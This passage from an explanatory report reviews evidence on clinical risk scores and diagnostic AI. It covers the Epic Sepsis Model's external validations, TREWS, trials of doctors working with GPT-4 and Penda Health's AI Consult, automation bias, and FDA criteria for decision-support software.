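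The same summary suggests another explanation. Patients, families and staff did not see symptoms or aggressive treatment as serious shortcomings of care, and they kept following the usual patterns after receiving reliable forecasts. The researchers had treated the problem as a lack of information, but many decision-makers did not think there was a problem. This fits the eleventh explanation on Lynn's list, that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve the care of dying patients. The trial can't confirm that explanation, because no group of hospitals tried changing the usual care instead.

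### Timing, action and delivery

The chest pain studies are the best evidence on whether delivery affects doctors' decisions, because the medical question stayed much the same while the way the probability reached the doctor changed. Decisions changed when an assistant handed over the probability, hardly anyone used it when it was on a worksheet, and some decisions changed again when the ECG machine printed it. The formula and the hospitals also differed, so delivery may not explain all of these differences. But in Pittsburgh, use collapsed within one hospital and with the same formula. SUPPORT shows that good delivery is not enough to change decisions, since most of its forecasts arrived on time and a nurse was there to explain them.

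The chest pain and SUPPORT predictions differed more clearly in timing than in accuracy. An emergency doctor gets the ECG minutes before having to choose a bed for the patient. A doctor who receives a survival estimate on the patient's third day in hospital has usually begun treatment and can put off discussing resuscitation. The head injury predictions also came early, while doctors were still deciding on ventilation and monitoring.

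Doctors could also act more directly on the head injury and chest pain probabilities. A low chance of ischaemia is a reason to choose a cheaper bed, and a very low chance of recovery is a reason to stop intensive treatment, provided the patient would agree.

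## The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score used widely before outside testing

Printing the chest pain probability on the electrocardiogram saved doctors a calculation, but staff still had to record the answers about the patient's pain. An electronic patient record can remove most of that work because it already holds the patient's pulse, laboratory results and prescriptions. Nobody has to fill in the form or type the codes that slowed the Leeds program. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses data in the record to score a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

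Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances of survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are vague. Doctors have to decide which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care, and they still miss many cases.

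### How the score becomes an alert

The first version of the model used penalised logistic regression, a variant of the method behind the chest pain instrument. Its weights are smaller, so the formula relies less on chance patterns in its data. Epic built this version from the records of three health care organisations. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

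The alert prompts the clinician to consider treating the patient for sepsis. The clinician still has to examine the patient and decide.

### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported the first major outside test. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

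Researchers usually judge such scores by the "area under the curve". For every possible threshold, they plot the share of sepsis patients who score above it against the share of other patients who do, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score that separated the two groups perfectly would have an area of 1, and a coin toss would have an area of 0.5. The Epic model's area at Michigan was 0.63.

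The area doesn't show how many alerts staff would receive, which depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. The next table gives the numbers for Michigan's threshold of 6, calculated from the published totals.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the stays with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%.

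Even that figure overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already given all but 183 of the 843 patients timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up. These figures also count each stay only once, although a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

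Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would then have missed more. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested.

Different definitions of sepsis and its onset better explain the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Epic had reported areas under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected to its use of billing codes to identify sepsis. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment clinicians intervened. Later tests elsewhere mostly produced results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*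 (2026) combined outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average area of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

### A score that follows the doctor

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, measures lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and may start antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This was the Ouija board problem again, but now the doctor's suspicion could enter the calculation unnoticed.

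Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered by recalculating the model's performance with scores from progressively earlier parts of each hospital stay. They used data from 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
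| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The third row is the relevant one for an early warning, and there the model did no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, and an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no further information about a patient's risk. The second row shows the usual test for such models, which isn't strict enough because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases.

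The first row is also easy to misread. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, gives 87% as the share of high-risk patients the model identified, but that figure is the area under the curve. The model caught 79% of cases.

Some of the fall could have come from having less information, since a patient's record contains less early in the stay. But blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. Using only scores from before the first culture order reduced the area to 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before the first order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

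The model also did badly as an early warning elsewhere. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of cases and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can retrain it on its own patients, which may avoid the kind of mismatch suspected in the Scottish test of the Leeds program. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

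The new version is clearly better than the old one. In a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, described by Dutta and colleagues, the area under the curve was 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and the new one did better at all four. For each system, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of cases.

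| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Area before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

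The second row shows that the new version depends much less on the doctor's suspicion. The last row makes the result less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no count. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

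Dutta and colleagues tested the new version in nine hospitals in the north-east of the United States, without showing the scores to clinicians. Its area under the curve was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis that Epic had trained it to predict. It was 0.94 on the definition American authorities use for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 on the one they use for public health statistics. Using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the area from 0.89 to 0.75. In the Michigan data, a lactate order was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in 47% of sepsis cases, more than any other order. The team's conclusion that performance did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis is therefore too favourable.

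The definition of sepsis that Epic used for training also creates a difficulty, because it counts a patient as infected only if a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly identifies a patient whom every doctor overlooks, researchers will count that alert as a false alarm. When the Leeds team's patients had an operation for appendicitis, the final diagnosis depended much less on what the doctors had suspected.

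Researchers also disagree about how to score a model that makes dozens of predictions for each patient. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Harry Selker, who had led the trial of printed chest pain probabilities, was a co-author. The area under the curve was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

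They argue that the usual method makes the model look more accurate than it is. Patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alarm because they typically stayed for less than five hours, compared with almost a week for patients with sepsis. The hourly method is closer to what a clinician experiences. But these hospitals ran the model without retraining it on their own patients. Prediction-by-prediction tests of retrained versions, which used somewhat different methods, gave better results, with scores of 0.84 in Dutta's hospitals and 0.75 to 0.85 in the four health systems. Retraining may explain part of the difference.

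### Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts

A good area under the curve does not mean that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model might help them. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version. The study compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen because staff started recording milder cases. The eight-hospital trial of the Leeds program had the same basic weakness.

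The evidence is better for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital where TREWS replaced a simpler pop-up alert that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. Clinicians could confirm a TREWS alert after assessing the patient.

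In 2022, Adams and colleagues (not the Adams who led the Leeds program's eight-hospital trial) reported on its use in five hospitals. According to the 2026 review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the study included 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies adjusted rates of roughly 17.6% and 14.3%. If prompt confirmation caused the difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients.

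The study can't establish that quick responses improved patients' outcomes, because nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with typical symptoms, who are easier to treat. Slow responses may also have been more common on overstretched wards, where patients do worse for other reasons. But if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death, quick responses could look less helpful than they were. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences the hospital recorded.

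The comparison is also more about the clinicians' response than the software. Every patient in it had an alert, so it does not show how they would have done without TREWS. It supports the modest claim that an alert is more likely to help if somebody assesses the patient soon afterwards.

A randomised trial in Thailand avoided these problems but measured a smaller effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when their doctors had alerts from a machine-learning system, compared with about 60% with ordinary care. Only three of the 11 studies in that review looked at what happened to patients after a hospital introduced such alerts.

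### How many alerts a doctor can check

Whether staff can assess patients promptly depends on the number of alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that the threshold with the best balance between missed cases and false alarms would have flagged 21.2% of 198,494 hospital visits in under six months. That is about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of whom would have developed sepsis. If a careful assessment takes ten minutes (an assumption made here for illustration), each day's alerts would take clinicians about 42 hours, including 37 spent on false alarms.

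Staff who receive many false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts without investigating them, which is known as alert fatigue. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to workload and fatigue as much as to the model. This habit is understandable, because a doctor who dismissed every alert in the 2021 Michigan test would have been right 88% of the time. However, that doctor would be making the final decision in every case without checking any of the alerts.

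Many hospitals reduce interruptions by muting repeat alerts for several hours. This does not make the remaining alerts more accurate, and an early false alarm could silence a later alert just as the patient is becoming ill. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hourly area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Hospitals can do more by choosing the threshold from their own data. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The first version of the model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a nine-hospital study summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital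 factors*. Those hospitals would probably benefit most from a good warning.

A model needs testing after installation as well as before, because patients and practice change. After nurses reported receiving too many alerts, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts sent before and during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The complaints were a useful warning, but a hospital that counts its own alerts can detect a problem without waiting for complaints.

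Monitoring a model's accuracy becomes harder once clinicians see the score. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Testing a model silently first, as Dutta and colleagues did, gives the hospital a baseline unaffected by the alerts.

Checking the score's accuracy takes people with access to the whole hospital's records, whatever regulators require of the company. A doctor on a ward can notice that many alerts are false, but cannot easily identify the patients who developed sepsis without an alert. In the 2021 Michigan test, there were 1,709 such patients.

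## Language models in diagnosis, with and without a doctor

The Epic score relies mainly on numbers and codes that staff enter in the record. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can work from a doctor's notes in ordinary prose, generate its own questions and name any disease that occurs in the text it was trained on. It therefore avoids one of the main objections of the 1970s, that a program could choose only from a fixed list of diseases, but its probabilities are harder to interpret than those of the Leeds program.

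### What a stated probability means

The Leeds program based its probabilities on counts of real patients. A language model instead learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word (a "token"), and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. If it writes "appendicitis, 80%", the 80% is also predicted text. The figure may be accurate, because the text included a lot of medicine, but nothing in the method ensures that 80 out of 100 such patients would have appendicitis.

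Researchers can obtain a model's probabilities in two ways, and *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares them. They can ask for its best three guesses with a percentage for each, or make it choose from numbered diagnoses and look up the probability it gave the chosen number. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) extends the second method to diagnoses with longer names. It adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each name to get a score $s_i$, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The usual way to do this is

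$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Like Bayes' theorem, this method can't account for a disease missing from the list. A disease with a long or unusual name can also get a low score for reasons unrelated to the patient.

To test calibration, researchers sort the diagnoses into bands by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of diagnoses that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each band, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 60 diagnoses a confidence of 95%, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. It gives another 40 a confidence of 65%, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

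A model can do badly on this measure and still estimate probabilities better than doctors. In 2023, Rodman and colleagues compared GPT-4's estimates in five cases with those of 553 clinicians. GPT-4 was closer to the correct probability in all five cases before a test and after a negative result, but its advantage was less consistent after a positive result. More recent work looks at harder conditions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) examines overconfidence when clinical information is missing, as it usually is when a patient has just arrived. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* inserts evidence for a chosen wrong diagnosis and measures the probability the model then assigns to that diagnosis.

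### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Much of the later research responds to a surprising result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written summaries of cases). All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The vignettes came from the 105 difficult cases on which Berner and colleagues had tested QMR and three other programs in 1994. Nobody had published the vignettes, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers.

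Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, −4 to 8 points). The researchers also ran GPT-4 three times without a doctor. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30).

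The doctors with GPT-4 would apparently have scored much higher by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompt wording mattered, since they had refined their own prompt in advance while the doctors had no training in writing prompts. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), they also proposed that doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

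A vignette tests the step from findings to diagnosis, after someone has questioned and examined the patient and decided what to include. Blois thought that this earlier work might need a human. Goh and colleagues warned that their results did not support using a model without a doctor's oversight. The model's score is also based on only six cases.

Later trials found more benefit for doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a 2025 trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a gain of 27.5 points among doctors who had taken a course on using such models. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured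 the effect of having the model but not how much the training helped. The doctors without the model scored only 42.6%, which left more room for improvement than in the American trials.

### Who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but changed how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. Their version of GPT-4 listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised each diagnosis. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first.

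| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The doctor-first group scored 75% before they consulted the model, so their gain afterwards may come partly from thinking about the case a second time, as in Friedman's 1999 study of QMR and Iliad. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

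The order also affected the model, so this doesn't settle which order is better. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. Doctors who enter their own opinion before asking for the model's may get much of their own back, just as the first Epic score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A hospital could keep the two opinions independent by having the doctor record a diagnosis and not showing it to the model until the model has produced its own.

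### Cases that unfold one question at a time

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tried to test information gathering as well. They used 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series that had supplied INTERNIST-1's test cases. The doctor or program started with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case and revealed only what the doctor or program asked for.

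| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 (a later OpenAI model) | 79% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, economical setting | 80% | $2,397 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of the doctors keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The model is instructed to update the probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but it has no table of frequencies to calculate them from. The large saving over o3 alone suggests that the panel helped the model choose tests, a task the King's jaundice program had done with a formula.

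The comparison with doctors is much less informative. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or other outside sources. A generalist with such a patient would normally look things up and call a specialist, so the 20% is a poor estimate of how often the health system would find the diagnosis.

All the cases also had a definite diagnosis that was interesting enough to publish. Almost half of the patients in the 1971 Leeds trial had non-specific pain, and a program that investigates every patient as a medical mystery could do them a lot of harm. The doctors and programs also didn't face a frightened patient who gave vague answers. When someone ordered a test that the published case did not include, the model that held the case details invented a plausible result.

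### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used a language model in ordinary care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that runs automatically.

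Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no concern, and a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. A red mark brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to have the tool, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published reductions.

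| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With it | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits with an unresolved red warning as those whose warnings stayed hidden (35 to 40%). Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. This is good evidence that installing the software was not enough, but Penda had also fixed slow responses during the first month, and the study can't separate the effect of that fix from the effect of the coaching.

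The raters judged written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. The same doubt applies to the structured form at Leeds. Two raters looking at the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

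The colours give a rough test of calibration. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red mark for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% with green. The colours therefore helped separate better visits from worse ones, but a clinician who took green to mean that the diagnosis was right would have been wrong about one time in five. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not differ by colour.

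Patients seen with AI Consult did not clearly do better than the others. After eight days, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics that made a larger effort to follow up patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics.

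The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the true effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool may have little effect on the number of failures. Experts again judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult, but the researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The trial used GPT-4o, and the researchers expect newer models to reason better. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

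### Whether the clinician catches the errors

The usual argument for leaving a clinician in charge is that he will catch the model's mistakes, but he may also reject its correct answers. Suppose the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, the clinician spoils a share $u$ of its right answers and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong ones. The clinician improves on the model only if

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,u$$

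If a model is right 70% of the time and a clinician corrects half of its errors, the clinician can wrongly change up to 21% of its right answers before the review lowers overall accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, the limit is under 6%. Clinicians therefore have to be more selective about overruling a model as it improves. This calculation counts all errors as equal, so a clinician who prevents one death but introduces several trivial mistakes could still do more good than harm.

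The trial in Kenya offers some evidence about $u$. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases. At most 82 of those cases involved neutral, unsafe or inappropriate advice, so clinicians ignored safe and appropriate advice in at least 150. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of the 1,000 cases.

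Some of those clinicians may have known something that was not in the notes. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But the two deaths that Korom and colleagues reviewed show that missing a warning can be dangerous. An infant with low oxygen died early in the study after AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had produced several warnings but, as it was set to do, had not displayed them.

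Researchers have deliberately added errors to a model's advice to see how often doctors reject bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half had access to ChatGPT's normal advice on six vignettes. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the six. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

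Doctors averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If these averages cover all six vignettes and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial is strong evidence of automation bias, because the doctors had training, time and a free choice. It had no group without a model, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. The test was also severe, because the model was wrong half the time.

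Warning doctors that a model's advice may be wrong can help them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was again wrong in half of the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning may be less effective in practice, because other models can easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but may make the same mistakes that a model makes on its own.

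*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Much of the gain disappeared when the model's output was biased. The less experienced doctors, who benefit most from the advice, may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Skill after exposure to AI

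A clinician can catch errors only if he can still do the work himself. Agweyu and colleagues warn that reliance on a model could erode this ability, citing a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study concerned a program that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced the program, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the program.

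The study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them, so the program may not have caused the fall of six points in three months. If it did, the fall is alarming. The study also concerned a program that recognises images, and searching a screen is a different skill from working out a diagnosis.

The evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. One possible reason for the difference is that AI Consult responds to what the clinician has already written, so the clinician has to make an attempt first, whereas the colonoscopy program marks the growth while the doctor is still looking for it.

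However, Penda measured this learning while the tool was still running. The Leeds doctors also improved, but they slipped back when the feedback stopped. Penda may not want to test whether its clinicians would do the same. Korom told Time that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

### Letting a model act alone

There is only weak evidence that a doctor's review improves a model's diagnoses on written cases. In every trial in the table above, the model alone scored at least as well as doctors using it, and the extra time doctors spent did not measurably improve accuracy. Many patients also have no doctor to review a model's diagnosis. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries. For some patients in sub-Saharan Africa, the realistic alternative to a model acting alone is a long wait or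 no care.

The argument works best for a task with complete information, a limited range of answers and mistakes that somebody will notice before they do much damage. The system would also need to pass unusual cases to a person. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that roughly fits this description. Doctronic's program renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each renewal, but a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

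Diagnosing a new patient is much harder to hand over to a model. The model has to identify the cases it should pass to a clinician, which depends on calibration, and one in five visits that AI Consult marked green had a diagnostic error. One model may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics. None of the trials described here let a model treat patients by itself, so the 92% a model scored on vignettes can't be compared with a doctor's results on a ward.

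The vignettes also include findings that someone had to collect from the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who saw an infant with a heart defect, later confirmed by a specialist. She credits AI Consult with the discovery and says she would have sent the infant home on any other day. But she was the one who heard the sign of the defect, a whooshing sound in the infant's chest, through a stethoscope.

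## How American and European law treats the clinician's review

The Leeds team compared their program to a stethoscope partly because a doctor was free to disregard it. A similar idea in American law helps determine which diagnostic software the government regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if the doctor can review the basis of its advice and the software meets certain other conditions.

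A company may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device. Software that falls outside the legal definition of a device needs neither, so the doctor's review partly replaces the FDA's.

### The four conditions

A program must meet all four conditions to avoid regulation as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The table applies the conditions to a hypothetical modern version of the King's jaundice program. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the program prints a probability for each disease and the findings that raised or lowered it.

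| Condition | The jaundice program |
|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body | Meets it, if it uses the written report of a liver scan and not the image |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Meets it |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Unclear, but FDA would probably not enforce the device rules |
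| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them | Depends on what else it tells the doctor |

The fourth condition requires more than printing the findings. FDA also recommends that developers describe the program's method, data and test results in plain language, and that the program point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The King's team would have had to tell doctors that the frequencies came from 309 patients in a specialised liver unit, and that nearly a quarter of the program's "certain" diagnoses there were wrong. Both facts could have helped a doctor in a district hospital.

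One of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails only this condition. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, the make-up of those cases or the variables behind a recommendation. FDA therefore considers it a device.

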